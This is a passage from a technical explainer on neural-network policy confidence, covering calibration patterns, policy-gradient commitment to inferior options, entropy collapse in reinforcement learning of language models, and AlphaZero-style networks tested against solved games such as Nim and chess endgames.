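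This possible explanation of the 2018 figure is untested, but some details of the experiment fit it. The baseline attacker sometimes divided the pieces unevenly, and a correct defence then reduced the potential of the next board, so boards of quite different sizes could occur within a game. The networks also put wrong values on some pieces, since they sometimes preferred to destroy an empty set. But a network that counted pieces would never make that mistake, because it would value any non-empty set above an empty one, so at least some of the trained networks' errors must have been of another kind.

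### Sensing an easy choice but getting it wrong

Confidence can also rise with the value gap on errors when a policy uses its information correctly. In the simple noise model, only the estimate itself indicates how easy a particular choice is. Rausch and Zehetleitner add a separate source of evidence about how easy it is. They give the example of a driver trying to see in heavy rain whether a traffic light is red or green. The driver has an impression of the colour, but can also see the rain and allow for it.

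A game position may show that one option must be much better without making it obvious which one. On a board with a potential of 0.95, the uneven attacker in the 2018 experiments always left a difference of at least 0.19 between the sets. A network trained against that attacker could learn to expect large differences on such boards and still misjudge which set was heavier.

The noise model shows what this does to confidence. At a known gap g, a preference of size x has a relative likelihood proportional to exp(g × x) if it is right and exp(−g × x) if it is wrong. Dividing one by the other and taking the logarithm gives

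log-odds of being right = 2 × g × x.

At a gap of 0.5, the average wrong preference is 0.64, which justifies 65% confidence. At a gap of 2, the average wrong preference is only 0.37, but it justifies 82% confidence because preferences of that size are rarely wrong when the gap is so large. A policy that has information about the size of the gap but not its direction is therefore more confident in its wrong choices at the larger gap, even though it is perfectly calibrated.

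Rausch and Zehetleitner simulated four million choices for each of 36 combinations of conditions. When the evidence about difficulty was reliable, confidence rose as choices became easier, for both correct choices and errors, which they call the double increase pattern. When that evidence was very noisy, the folded-X pattern returned. Confidence that used the evidence about difficulty predicted correctness at least as well as confidence that ignored it, and better when the evidence was reliable.

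Rising confidence on errors therefore doesn't by itself show that a policy's confidence is unsound. The policy may have correctly detected a large gap in value but misidentified the better option. Without accuracy figures, we can't tell from the 2018 plots whether this happened or the pieces were badly weighted.

### Responding to evidence for the chosen option

In a choice between two options, confidence should depend on how much more evidence there is for one than for the other. But people's confidence often responds more to the evidence for the option they chose than to the evidence against it, which psychologists call the positive evidence bias.

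Confidence based only on the chosen set's estimated potential can rise with the value gap even on wrong choices, if positions with larger gaps also have more evidence for both sets. Suppose two sets have true potentials of 0.10 and 0.06, but a network estimates them at 0.08 and 0.09 and picks the wrong one. On a fuller board, the true potentials are 0.50 and 0.30, a gap five times as large, and the network estimates them at 0.40 and 0.41. It again picks the wrong set by a margin of 0.01, so confidence based on the difference between the estimates would stay the same. Confidence based on the chosen set alone would rise, because that set's estimate goes from 0.09 to 0.41.

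Kozyra, O'Neill and Fleming (2026), in *Confidence is detection-like in high-dimensional spaces*, show that the bias can arise from a correct calculation. Suppose an observer has to choose between two categories but also considers others, up to a total of k. The observer's confidence is then the softmax over all k pieces of evidence, multiplied by a constant μ that measures how reliable the evidence is. Its sensitivity to the evidence for the chosen category, divided by its sensitivity to the evidence for an unchosen category i, is

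1 + sum of exp(μ × (evidence for j − evidence for i)), over every category j other than i and the chosen one.

With two categories, confidence responds equally strongly to evidence for the chosen category and evidence for the other. With ten, and equal evidence for all the unchosen ones, it responds nine times as strongly to evidence for the chosen category as to evidence for any one alternative. This is because more evidence for the chosen category increases its lead over all nine alternatives, while more evidence for one alternative reduces only one of those leads.

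Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023), in *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, had already found the bias in neural networks that classified handwritten digits and reported their confidence. Kozyra and colleagues retrained these networks on sets of two to ten different digits. They compared low-noise, low-contrast images with images that had twice the noise and higher contrast. They adjusted the contrasts so that the networks were right 55% of the time on both kinds, which meant that a difference in accuracy couldn't explain any difference in confidence. They conclude that the number of categories can produce the bias in networks and change its strength.

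The bias towards positive evidence doesn't carry over directly to a policy's probabilities. The digit networks had a separate output that learned to predict whether the answer was correct. A two-option policy's confidence depends only on the difference between its two logits, so the bias would have to affect the logits themselves. In a game with many legal moves, the highest probability depends on every move's logit, as in the formula above. Comparing moves in pairs removes this dependence, which comes from the final softmax.

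### High confidence far from the training data

Many neural networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network built from ReLUs and weighted sums is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions and each output is a linear function of the input within each region.

Multiplying an input by a larger and larger number m eventually brings it into a region that it never leaves. From then on, the logit difference is

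logit difference = slope × m + constant.

Unless the slope is zero, the logit difference grows without limit and confidence approaches 100%. If the slope is 0.5 and the constant is −1, confidence is 73% at m = 4, 98% at m = 10 and 99.99% at m = 20. The slope's sign determines which option the network favours, and training may not have tested that sign on inputs near these.

In *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data and How to Mitigate the Problem*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved that ReLU classifiers become highly confident far from their training data in almost every direction. Temperature scaling doesn't solve the problem, because it only makes confidence grow more slowly. Hein et al. proposed training the network to give low confidence on artificial inputs that resemble noise.

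In the attacker-defender game, a large value gap can fall outside a network's training data, as it did for the 2018 defenders that trained only on nearly even divisions. If such a network favoured the wrong set on a lopsided division, its confidence might increase as the division became more uneven.

The theorem describes what happens when the input grows without limit, so it doesn't predict high confidence on unfamiliar positions in games where the input can't grow that way, though such positions may still get it. In the attacker-defender game, a board that the defender can win has limited potential, which also limits how many pieces it can hold. Programs for Connect Four usually represent each square with zeros and ones, so a legal position can't be scaled up at all.

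### What does a folded X prove?

The folded-X pattern began as a prediction of how confidence would behave if it were a calculated probability of being right. Some researchers then treated a brain signal or behaviour that showed the pattern as a measure of confidence. Researchers disagree about whether sound confidence must show the pattern and whether other calculations can also produce it.

*Limitations of Proposed Signatures of Bayesian Confidence* (Adler and Ma, 2018) showed that confidence on errors doesn't always fall as choices get easier, even when it is calculated correctly. As Rausch and Zehetleitner summarise the result, it needn't fall if the evidence is only probabilistically related to the right answer. Strong evidence can then point to the wrong answer by chance, so a correct calculation can produce a high-confidence error. This doesn't affect a test of individual choices in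 a solved game, because the position determines which option is better. It would affect a test that counted a move as wrong whenever the player went on to lose the game.

Experiments on people have also produced conflicting results. Besides the studies that found the pattern, Rausch and Zehetleitner list six that didn't. Three found that confidence on errors rose as the choices became easier, two found almost no change, and in the sixth the participants were divided between the two patterns. Rausch and Zehetleitner noticed that in the three studies with rising confidence, the experimenters had varied difficulty separately from the feature that determined the answer. In two of these, participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, while the experimenters varied how many dots moved together. In the click and population tasks, the balance of evidence set the difficulty, so participants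 may have found it harder to sense the difficulty separately.

Timing may also explain the disagreement, since participants who report their choice and confidence together may use a different strategy from those who report confidence afterwards. This doesn't fit the results of one task, in which participants judged the orientation of briefly shown patterns. Their confidence on errors rose whether they reported it with their choice or afterwards.

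Other calculations can produce the folded X. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* compares three models, including one in which the same internal signal determines both the choice and the confidence, and all three reproduce the pattern. *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation* (2025) tests seven rules for deriving confidence from a network's outputs. All seven, including one based on positive evidence, predicted lower confidence on errors in the easier condition than in the harder one. The drop was small for the softmax rule, from 3.01 to 3.00 on the rating scale, and for humans, from 2.74 to 2.68. Relying on positive evidence therefore doesn't reverse the pattern in every task.

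*Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports* argues that the experiment by Sanders and colleagues couldn't determine whether people calculate a probability of being right. Rausch and Zehetleitner recommend fitting competing models instead of relying on the pattern alone. For a game-playing policy, a folded X is consistent with independent noise but doesn't prove it, and the lack of one doesn't prove that the policy's confidence is faulty.

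### Measurements that would tell the causes apart

In a solved game, experimenters can construct positions for which the causes predict different results. No such tests accompany the 2018 figure, but all of the following would be possible in the attacker-defender game:

1. Measure the error rate in each band of value gap. With independent noise of constant size, errors become rare quickly as the gap grows. If misjudgements scale with the position, the error rate can stay level.
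2. Multiply all the piece counts by the same number, keeping the total potential below 1. If wrong weights cause the errors, the preference should usually keep its sign and grow roughly in proportion. A network that misjudged each position independently would often switch to the better set as the gap grew.
3. Add the same pieces to both sets. This leaves the potential difference unchanged and raises the total. A piece-counting network's confidence would not change. If confidence rises, the network is responding to the amount of evidence or to signs that the choice matters.
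4. Compare groups of positions with equal accuracy but different total potential, as Kozyra and colleagues did with images. Higher confidence in the group with more potential would point to positive evidence. If accuracy rises along with confidence when the total is higher, the network may be sensing correctly how easy the choices are.
5. Add a single piece at each level in turn and record how much the logit difference changes. In a linear network, these changes are the weights the network has learned, and the experimenter can compare them with the true potentials. In a network with hidden layers, they may differ from board to board.
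6. Average the logit differences of several independently trained networks. With unit noise that is independent between networks, averaging nine of them cuts the error rate at a gap of 0.5 from 31% to 7%. Errors that all the networks share would remain.
7. Train some networks with uneven divisions and others without them, then compare their confidence on the same uneven boards. If unfamiliarity causes the confident errors, they should be less common in the first group, even on boards that neither group met in training.

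The number of pieces, the total potential and the distance from the training data often increase together in ordinary play, so a sample of positions from normal games, no matter how large, may leave the cause uncertain. A few hundred pairs of positions, each constructed to differ in only one of these factors, could separate their effects.

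## How can reinforcement learning make a policy certain of an inferior option?

A policy can become certain of the worse option even when the two options are easy to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, it receives a reward only for the option it tries, and its current probabilities determine what it tries. A few unlucky early draws can therefore lead it to try the better option too rarely to correct its mistake.

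### Four draws of the worse option

Suppose option A always pays 1.0, option B always pays 0.7, and the policy starts at 50% for each. A basic policy gradient method repeats these steps:

1. The policy draws an option at random according to its probabilities and receives the reward.
2. The training program subtracts a reference reward, called the baseline, from the reward received. Using no baseline is the same as using a baseline of 0.
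3. The program multiplies the result by the step size and by 1 minus the probability of the chosen option. It adds this amount to the chosen option's score and subtracts it from the other's.
4. The next draw uses the new probabilities.

With a step size of 1 and no baseline, if the policy draws B first, B's logit rises by 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and A's falls by the same amount. The logit difference is now 0.7 in B's favour, so the policy has a 67% chance of drawing B next, even though A's reward is higher.

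The table shows what happens if the policy draws B four times in a row. In the last column, the baseline is the policy's expected reward, which starts at 0.85.

| Draws of B so far | Probability of A, no baseline | Probability of A, expected reward as baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 54% |
| 2 | 24% | 58% |
| 3 | 18% | 63% |
| 4 | 15% | 68% |

Without a baseline, any positive reward makes the chosen option more likely. Each draw of B therefore raises the chance of drawing B again, and four draws of B in a row happen 21% of the time, compared with 6% if the probabilities had stayed at 50%. With the expected reward as a baseline, B's reward of 0.7 is below the baseline, so each draw of B makes A more likely.

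The baseline makes no difference to the average update. If p is the probability of A and b is the baseline, the average change in the logit difference between A and B, for a step size of 1, is

p × 2(1 − b)(1 − p) − (1 − p) × 2(0.7 − b)p = 2p(1 − p) × 0.3.

The baseline cancels out, and the average update favours A in both cases. What the baseline changes is the effect of an unlucky run.

### Why escape is slow

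In the formula above, the average update is proportional to p(1 − p) times the value gap. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50%, about 0.01 when p is 1%, and about 0.001 when p is 0.1%. It is equally small at 99% and 99.9%, so a policy nearly certain of the wrong option learns as slowly as one nearly certain of the right option.

The training-time formula derived earlier also gives the time needed to get back to 50%. If the logit difference is L in B's favour and the policy follows the average gradient in small steps, then

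number of steps × step size = (L + (exp(L) − exp(−L)) / 2) / gap.

With a gap of 0.3 and a step size of 1, a policy that gives A 10% needs about 22 steps to bring it to 50%. Starting from 1% it needs 180 steps, from 0.1% about 1,700, and from 0.01% about 16,700. A policy that learns from individual draws has to draw A first, which at 0.1% happens once in a thousand draws on average.

### Larger gaps make escape faster

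Early commitment can explain why a policy is 99% confident in the wrong option. It doesn't explain why confidence on errors would rise with the value gap, as confidence did with the potential difference in the attacker-defender study. The formula predicts that confidence on errors would fall as the gap grows, because the time needed to escape the wrong option is inversely proportional to the gap.

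Suppose a policy starts with 99% probability on the worse option in several positions, then trains for 100 steps with a step size of 1. Where the options' true values differ by 0.1, the policy still gives the worse option 99%. That probability is 98% at a difference of 0.3 and 84% at 0.5, and at 0.6 the policy favours the better option. If the policy starts out equally confident in every position, its confidence in the remaining errors falls as the value difference grows.

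The relation can reverse if larger gaps come with larger rewards. Doubling the rewards in the first example to 2.0 and 1.4 also doubles the gap. Without a baseline, four draws of B then leave the policy 93% confident in B instead of 85%. This resembles the errors described in the previous section, which scale with the position. But in the attacker-defender game a win earns the same reward on every board, so reward size can't explain the 2018 result.

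### When commitment becomes permanent

In the basic policy gradient method, updates shrink as the policy approaches certainty. The natural policy gradient, a variant designed to learn faster, prevents this slowdown by dividing each update by the probability of the chosen option. With exact gradients, it reaches the best option much sooner, but with sampled rewards, it can become permanently certain of an inferior one.

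In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed that reinforcement learning can make a policy settle on the worse of two options, which paid 1 and 0. They set the baseline to −1, so even a reward of 0 made the chosen option more likely. They did 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes, and the policy settled on the worse option in 5%, 14% and 22% of runs, from the smallest step size to the largest. They also proved that, with a negative baseline, the policy has a nonzero probability of choosing the worse option forever.

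Designers usually choose baselines to reduce the variance of the updates. To test whether variance was what mattered, Chung and colleagues used three options with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and a policy that initially chose them with probabilities of about 0.6%, 12% and 88%. They shifted the lowest-variance baseline up or down by 0.5, which gives two baselines with equal update variance. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best option, but in some runs with the lower one, the policy quickly became certain of the option worth 0.7.

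Some runs also failed with the minimum-variance baseline itself. When that baseline is below 0.7, each draw of the second-best option makes that option more likely. Any baseline between 0.7 and 1 prevents this, and the researchers proved that the policy then reaches the best option with probability 1, despite the higher variance. Setting such a baseline requires knowing the two highest rewards in advance. Using the policy's expected reward as the baseline is more practical, and it also led all 15 runs to the best option, though sometimes slowly.

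The same pattern appeared in a task with many successive choices. Chung and colleagues built a grid of four rooms, with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 in the rooms next to the start and a goal worth 1 in the farthest room. Policies trained with lower baselines lost their randomness sooner and tended to get stuck. With the lowest baseline, they eventually could not reach any goal within the time limit. Policies trained with higher baselines did better but were still not optimal.

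Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, explain such failures with a quantity they call the committal rate. It measures how fast the total probability of the other options shrinks when the policy draws the same option on every turn. The rate is α if that probability shrinks in proportion to 1/t^α after t draws, and infinite if it shrinks exponentially.

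To be certain of reaching the best option, a method must have a committal rate of at most 1 on every inferior option. Two sequences show why the boundary is at 1:

- If the probability of drawing something else is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the chance of drawing only the inferior option n times in a row is 1/(n + 1). This falls to zero, so the policy eventually tries something else.
- If that probability is 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on, the chance of drawing only the inferior option never falls below 50%. The policy may never try anything else.

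The basic softmax method has a committal rate of 1, while the natural gradient without a baseline has an infinite rate. A low rate doesn't guarantee success, since a policy that never changes has a rate of 0 and learns nothing.

The 2021 study also proves that a method with no outside information to distinguish the best option from the others can't both be sure of reaching the best option and have its shortfall in reward shrink faster than 1/t. The proof assumes that each option's reward is free of noise. Mei and colleagues see this trade-off between certainty and speed as one reason practical methods give different results from different random starting points. They count PPO, one of the algorithms in the attacker-defender study, among the methods based on the natural gradient.

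One remedy is to train several policies and keep the best. If each run fails 22% of the time, five independent runs will all fail only about once in 2,000 attempts. Another remedy is to draw training choices from a separate policy that keeps trying every option, and to correct the updates for the difference between the two policies. Chung and colleagues proved that this works with any bounded baseline, as long as the smallest probability of trying an option doesn't shrink too fast.

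### Exact gradients can also lead towards the wrong option

An exact gradient always raises the probability of the better of two options, but with three options it can at first favour an inferior one, even though it involves no random sampling. In their 2020 study of convergence rates, Mei and colleagues compared two starting policies on three options with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Both policies gave the worst option a probability of 94%. One gave the best option 5% and the second-best 1%, while the other gave them 1% and 5%.

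The first policy was close to optimal after 100 steps. The second moved towards the option worth 0.9 and took more than 7,000 steps to escape.

The second policy starts with an average reward of 0.149. The update rule given earlier changes each option's score in proportion to its probability times its reward minus the average reward. This product is 0.01 × 0.851 = 0.0085 for the best option and 0.05 × 0.751 = 0.0376 for the second-best, so the second-best option's score rises more than four times as fast. Once the second-best option has nearly all the probability, the average reward is close to 0.9. The best option's reward is then only about 0.1 above the average, and this difference is multiplied by a very small probability.

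### An update that doesn't vanish near certainty

The usual update to the chosen option's score is multiplied by 1 minus that option's probability, so it is small when the policy is nearly certain. Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2022), in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, drop this factor. Their method changes only the chosen option's score, adding the difference between the reward and the baseline, multiplied by the step size. If the baseline equals the policy's expected reward, the average update is the same as before. But individual updates stay large, so noise in the rewards can move a dominant option's score up and down until the policy samples another option.

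In one test, three options had average rewards of 0, 0 and 1, with random noise, and the policy started with a 99.99% probability of choosing the first. Within 1,000 steps, the policy learned to choose well with the alternative method, but learned nothing with the usual method or even the exact gradient. When the researchers removed the noise, every method failed from this starting point.

The alternative method's performance depends heavily on the baseline. In a test with rewards of 1, 2 and 3, a baseline that started at 4 helped the policy escape from certainty about an inferior option. With a baseline that started at −4, the method did worse than the usual one, even when the policy initially gave every option the same probability.

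Garg and colleagues also tested policies that had become certain through ordinary training. In MountainCar, a simulated task in which a weak car must build up speed to climb a hill, they swapped the left and right actions halfway through. The alternative method recovered, but the usual method did not when it used the settings that had worked best before the swap. The alternative method's advantage was smaller in a second control task and in a test with neural networks. Adding an entropy bonus did not seem to help the usual method. They did not test PPO or A2C.

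### Loss of entropy in language models

A language model is also a policy, and its options are tokens, the words or pieces of words that could come next. Developers often train models on mathematics and programming problems by having them write complete answers and rewarding those that pass an automatic check. During this training, entropy often falls close to zero, which means the model becomes nearly certain of almost every token.

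Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found this in 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained without measures to preserve entropy. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the performance gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. The researchers fitted the relation between the two as

performance = −a × exp(entropy) + b,

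where a and b depend on the model and the training data. On this formula, performance can't rise above b − a, the level at which entropy runs out.

Cui and colleagues trace the loss of entropy to the covariance between a token's log-probability and the change in its logit. Raising the logit of a token that is already likely lowers entropy, while raising the logit of a rare one increases it. In a choice between two options, adding 0.1 to the logit of an option at 90% lowers entropy by about 0.02, and adding 0.1 to one at 10% raises it by the same amount. The covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, which pushed entropy down. Cui and colleagues take the positive covariance early in training as a sign that the model's confidence was well calibrated, since the tokens it favoured tended to be the good ones. Falling entropy can therefore reflect successful learning as well as premature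 commitment.

Many of these models train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each problem and uses their average reward as the baseline. If all the answers fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. A correct answer that the model produces 1% of the time is missing from 92% of groups of eight. According to *STARE* (2026), answers within a group become more alike as entropy falls, which limits how long training remains useful.

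Entropy can also collapse when there is almost no success to reinforce. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that was supposed to write multi-line code edits but almost never solved the task. Its entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps, and its outputs shrank to about four tokens.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can raise a model's confidence in wrong answers. It compares the average log-probability per token in correct and incorrect answers from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Before training, the model generally gave correct answers higher probabilities. GRPO training raised the probabilities of both and narrowed the gap. Rewarding low entropy strengthened both effects, and an entropy bonus weakened them.

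A policy can still be less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained two models with six methods each and found higher token entropy in failed answers than in successful ones in all 12 cases. When they compared answers to the same questions, the difference was statistically clear in 10 of the 12. These studies compare right answers with wrong ones but don't measure the value gap between possible next tokens, so they can't show whether confidence on errors rises with that gap.

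### Remedies for entropy loss

Jin and colleagues switched on an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its level before training. Accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems kept rising and ended above that of the model trained without the bonus. This result conflicts with Cui and colleagues' formula, which, if it held generally, would mean that preserving entropy requires giving up performance.

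Other remedies change clipping, a rule in PPO and GRPO that stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by a set proportion. With the usual limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 1% to 1.2%, or from 50% to 60%. Jin and colleagues prevented the collapse by raising the upper limit to 28%, which lets rare but successful tokens gain more probability. Loosening the lower limit to 28% made the collapse worse because unsuccessful rare tokens could lose more probability. Tightening it to 12% helped, and *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also recommends a tighter lower limit. Raising the sampling temperature only delays the collapse, according to *STARE*.

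Cui and colleagues restrict updates on tokens with high covariance. Their Clip-Cov method leaves a small, random share of these tokens out of each update, while KL-Cov penalises changes to the policy on the tokens with the highest covariance. *Recipe*, a documentation page for verl, the training software they used, reports average benchmark scores for a 32-billion-parameter model of 45.8 with GRPO, 47.2 with a higher upper clipping limit, 50.3 with Clip-Cov and 52.2 with KL-Cov. The average gain for a 7-billion-parameter model was smaller, at 2.0 points.

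Yu and colleagues got less consistent results from single training runs with smaller models. Clip-Cov had the best average accuracy of the six methods at 3 billion parameters and KL-Cov at 7 billion. But the larger model's accuracy on one mathematics benchmark fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps of Clip-Cov training, as its answers grew to the length limit and no longer gave a final result in the required form. Another method, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero early in training and still reached 61% and 71% on the same benchmark with the two models. Across the six methods, final entropy did not predict which model would be most accurate.

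## What do solved games show about AlphaZero-style networks?

Solved games provide an exact value for every option, which the language-model studies lacked. Researchers have used them to check networks built like AlphaZero's, which output a policy and a forecast of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Most of these studies report how often the outputs are right, how far the forecasts are from the true values, or what happened in a few selected positions. They rarely report how the policy's confidence changes with the difference in value between options.

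Calculations without a named source are illustrations, not reported findings.

### How search combines the two outputs

The search selects moves by their average value so far, plus a bonus for moves that the policy gives high probability and the search has rarely tried. The policy therefore determines which moves the search tries first, and the value output determines how good each move appears once the search has tried it.

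If the policy puts 95% on a losing move but the value output correctly scores it as a loss, the move's average value drops and the search shifts to other moves. If the value output is also wrong, the search may not correct the mistake until it reaches finished games, where the rules determine the result.

Search can also turn a correct choice into a wrong one. Suppose the policy gives the better of two moves a probability of 80%, but errors in the value output make the worse move look better by 0.1. With c = 1, the visit-share formula from Grill and colleagues gives the better move 63% of the visits in a 50-visit search but only 26% in an 800-visit search. The share falls because a longer search gives more weight to the value output, including its errors.

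### Nim and parity

In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from several heaps. A player takes any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter on the board wins. The game has a complete and simple solution. Write the size of each heap in binary and count the ones in each column. For heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, this gives:

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
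| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The nim-sum has a 1 in every column with an odd count and a 0 elsewhere, so here it is 1001 in binary, or 9. If every count is even, the nim-sum is zero and the player to move loses against perfect play, because any move changes one heap and makes at least one count odd. From any position with an odd count, some move makes all the counts even. In the example, the only such move is to take the whole heap of nine.

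Parity, whether a count is odd or even, is hard for neural networks to learn. Changing a single digit reverses the answer, and knowing only part of the input gives no information about it. If the fifth heap in the example can hold anything from 0 to 9 counters, exactly one of those ten sizes makes the position lost, whatever the other four heaps hold. In chess, by contrast, seeing an extra queen on one half of the board gives some information about who is winning.

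Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained AlphaZero-style programs on Nim with five, six and seven heaps, always starting with heaps of 1, 3, 5 and so on. The policy and value shared a recurrent network, which reads its input as a sequence. The programs' ratings, based on games against earlier versions, rose quickly with five heaps and more slowly with six. With seven heaps, the ratings levelled off after about 420 rounds of training.

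The table gives the share of positions where the value output had the right sign. Zhou and Riis tested all positions with five heaps and 10,000 random ones with six and seven. The last column is calculated from the nim-sum rule, assuming every position is equally likely.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Search passes per move | Value output correct | Correct if it always predicted a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
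| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | Over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | About 50% | 93.6% |

The 90% for five heaps is weaker evidence than it looks, because nine in ten positions are wins for the player to move. With seven heaps, the network did far worse than a constant guess would do on evenly drawn positions. Its training data may explain this, since roughly half the positions in self-play come from the eventual winner's turns and half from the loser's. A network that has learned nothing useful therefore predicts a value of about zero, with a sign that is close to random.

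The policy's preferred move was correct much more often than a random choice when the game had five heaps, but with seven heaps the policy was almost indistinguishable from random play.

In the first of two control experiments that help locate the difficulty, Zhou and Riis replaced the five-heap network with tables that stored separate numbers for every position. The policy table reached about 80% accuracy, roughly twice the network's. The value table's results were close to the value network's. Self-play and search could therefore produce a much better policy than the network had learned, at least on this small board.

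In the second control, each player could take counters only from certain heaps, so the best plan was to take one counter at a time. The network learned this within ten rounds. The comparison doesn't fully isolate parity, because the new game is easier in other ways too. Zhou and Riis also acknowledge that their network is sensitive to the order of the heaps, which doesn't matter in Nim, and that they did not test every alternative design.

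The second control also shows why the definition of value matters. In one position, each player had eight counters left, and the policy put 93% of its probability on the first player's three ways of taking a single counter. Against perfect play, the first player loses from that position whatever they do. If only the result counts, the value gap between taking one counter and taking several is therefore zero. The policy's preference makes sense if delaying the loss gives the opponent more chances to make a mistake.

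### Confident errors that search did and did not correct

Zhou and Riis also examined individual positions. In the five-heap starting position, the policy assigned a probability of 97.9% to the only winning move. In another five-heap position, with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, it assigned 97.4% to taking eight counters from the last heap, which loses. Taking seven would have won. The policy was almost equally confident in both positions, and the value gap was the same, since each choice was between a forced win and a forced loss.

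The value output correctly scored the losing move as bad, at −0.99. Yet the search failed to find the winning move in over 4 million passes. After 64, 256 and 65,536 passes, it had visited that move only once (1.56%, 0.39% and 0.0015% of visits). Even the longest search visited it only about nine times.

The value output must also have scored the winning move or one of its rivals wrongly, because the policy's low probability for the winning move can't fully explain the failure. If the value output had scored the position after the winning move correctly on that one visit, and the losing moves correctly too, the winning move would have had by far the highest average and received most of the later visits. Identifying the policy's favourite as a losing move was not enough for the search to find the winning one.

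In a six-heap position, a long enough search did overcome the error. The policy put 47.4% on a losing move, and its next three choices also lost. The value output scored one of these at 0.62, wrongly indicating a win. The only winning move had about three visits after both 64 and 1,024 passes, but 53.7% of the visits after 65,536 and 99.1% after more than 4 million. Training used 60 passes per move in this game, so a search of that length would have done little to correct the policy.

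In the seven-heap starting position, the policy gave every move almost the same probability and the value output was close to zero after each. More than 4 million passes did not single out a winning move. (The nim-sum gives the winning moves as taking three from the heap of nine, seven from the heap of eleven or eleven from the heap of thirteen. Zhou and Riis list seven instead of three for the first, apparently by mistake.)

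Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero, made similar errors. In one position, which used blocked pawns to imitate a small game of Nim, the policy put 50.4% on a losing pawn move and 20.7% on the winning one. The value output scored the winning move much higher, so the search found it almost at once. In another position, from an actual game, White could force checkmate in five moves, but the policy put 35.9% on a different move and 16.5% on the winning one. The value output scored the two moves almost equally, and the search had not found the mate after examining more than a million positions.

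| Position | Policy's preferred move | Was it a winning choice? | Value after that move | Did search find the winning move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nim, 5 heaps, start | 97.9% | Yes | 0.97 | Yes |
| Nim, 5 heaps, later position | 97.4% | No | −0.99 | No, after over 4 million passes |
| Nim, 6 heaps, start | 92.8% | Yes | 0.56 | Yes |
| Nim, 6 heaps, later position | 47.4% | No | −0.99 | Yes, by 65,536 passes |
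| Nim, 7 heaps, start | Nearly uniform | No | Near 0 | No, after over 4 million passes |
| Chess, pawns imitating Nim | 50.4% | No | −0.63 | Yes, after a few positions |

Zhou and Riis chose these positions to illustrate strengths and failures, so the table can't show how common such errors are. It does show that a policy can be equally confident in a winning and a losing move, and that the outcome of a search depends on the value output's estimates for the alternatives.

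The six-heap starting position also has three winning moves of equal value. By the nim-sum rule, a player can win by taking two counters from the heap of three, the heap of seven or the heap of eleven. The policy gave 92.8% to taking them from the heap of three. Neither of the other two moves was among its top four, so each had at most 0.63%.

Chess endgames allow the same checks on a larger scale, because endgame tablebases store the exact result of every position with up to seven pieces. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque (2021) compared Leela Chess Zero with the tablebases on three- and four-piece endgames and on a sample of positions with king, queen and rook against king and queen. She tested a strong and an intermediate version of the network, each with its policy alone and with searches of 400, 800 and 1,600 passes.

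Haque sorted the positions by their distance from the end of the game. The policy's accuracy depended less on that distance than on how many positions shared it. Common kinds of position may also have come up more often in training, which could explain the result. It means that a policy can be unreliable in a simple position that is rare.

She also found positions where the policy alone chose the correct move but the search did not. In these cases, the value output was very wrong throughout the part of the search tree that followed the correct move. Some of the errors persisted at all three search lengths. Adding search therefore doesn't guarantee a better choice in every position, even if it improves play overall. These results come from 2021 networks, so they are weak evidence of how often current chess programs make such mistakes.

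### When the policy and the forecast disagree

AlphaZero's training penalises errors in the policy and the value forecast separately, and does not directly require the two to agree. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) examines the consequences in tic-tac-toe, four-by-four tic-tac-toe and Connect Four.

To compare the outputs, they turn the forecasts into a second policy by applying the value output to the position after each legal move and taking the softmax of the results. They then calculate the KL divergence from AlphaZero's usual policy, which they define by the search's visit counts, to this value-based one. Zero means the two policies agree exactly, and larger numbers mean more disagreement.

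This is the closest any of these studies comes to comparing confidence with value gaps. But the gaps are the network's own estimates, so the score can be low when both outputs are wrong in the same way.

A high score doesn't always mean that either output is wrong. Since values run from −1 to 1, their softmax can never be very confident. If one of seven moves wins and the other six lose, the softmax of perfect values gives the winning move only 55%. A policy that correctly puts 100% on that move then has a divergence of 0.59. If all seven moves win and the policy puts 100% on one of them, the divergence is 1.95. The measure therefore gives a high score to any policy that is far more confident than the softmax, as a well-trained policy often is.

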